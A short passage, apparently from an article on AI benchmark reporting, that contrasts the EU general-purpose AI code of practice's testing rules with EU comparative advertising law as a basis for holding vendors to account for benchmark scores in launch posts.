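The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter requirements for testing. An appendix to its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both as experiments and as evidence about real use, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. But that chapter concerns tests for serious risks from the most advanced models, and companies report mainly to the EU's AI Office. The chapter doesn't require them to explain a change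 to a coding score in a launch post.

EU advertising law may be more relevant. A 2006 directive allows companies to compare their products with a competitor's if the comparison is objective, doesn't mislead, and covers features that are relevant and verifiable. Courts can order an advertiser to produce evidence for its factual claims. A public record of each score's source, settings and changes would make it much easier for a vendor to show that its launch table met those conditions.
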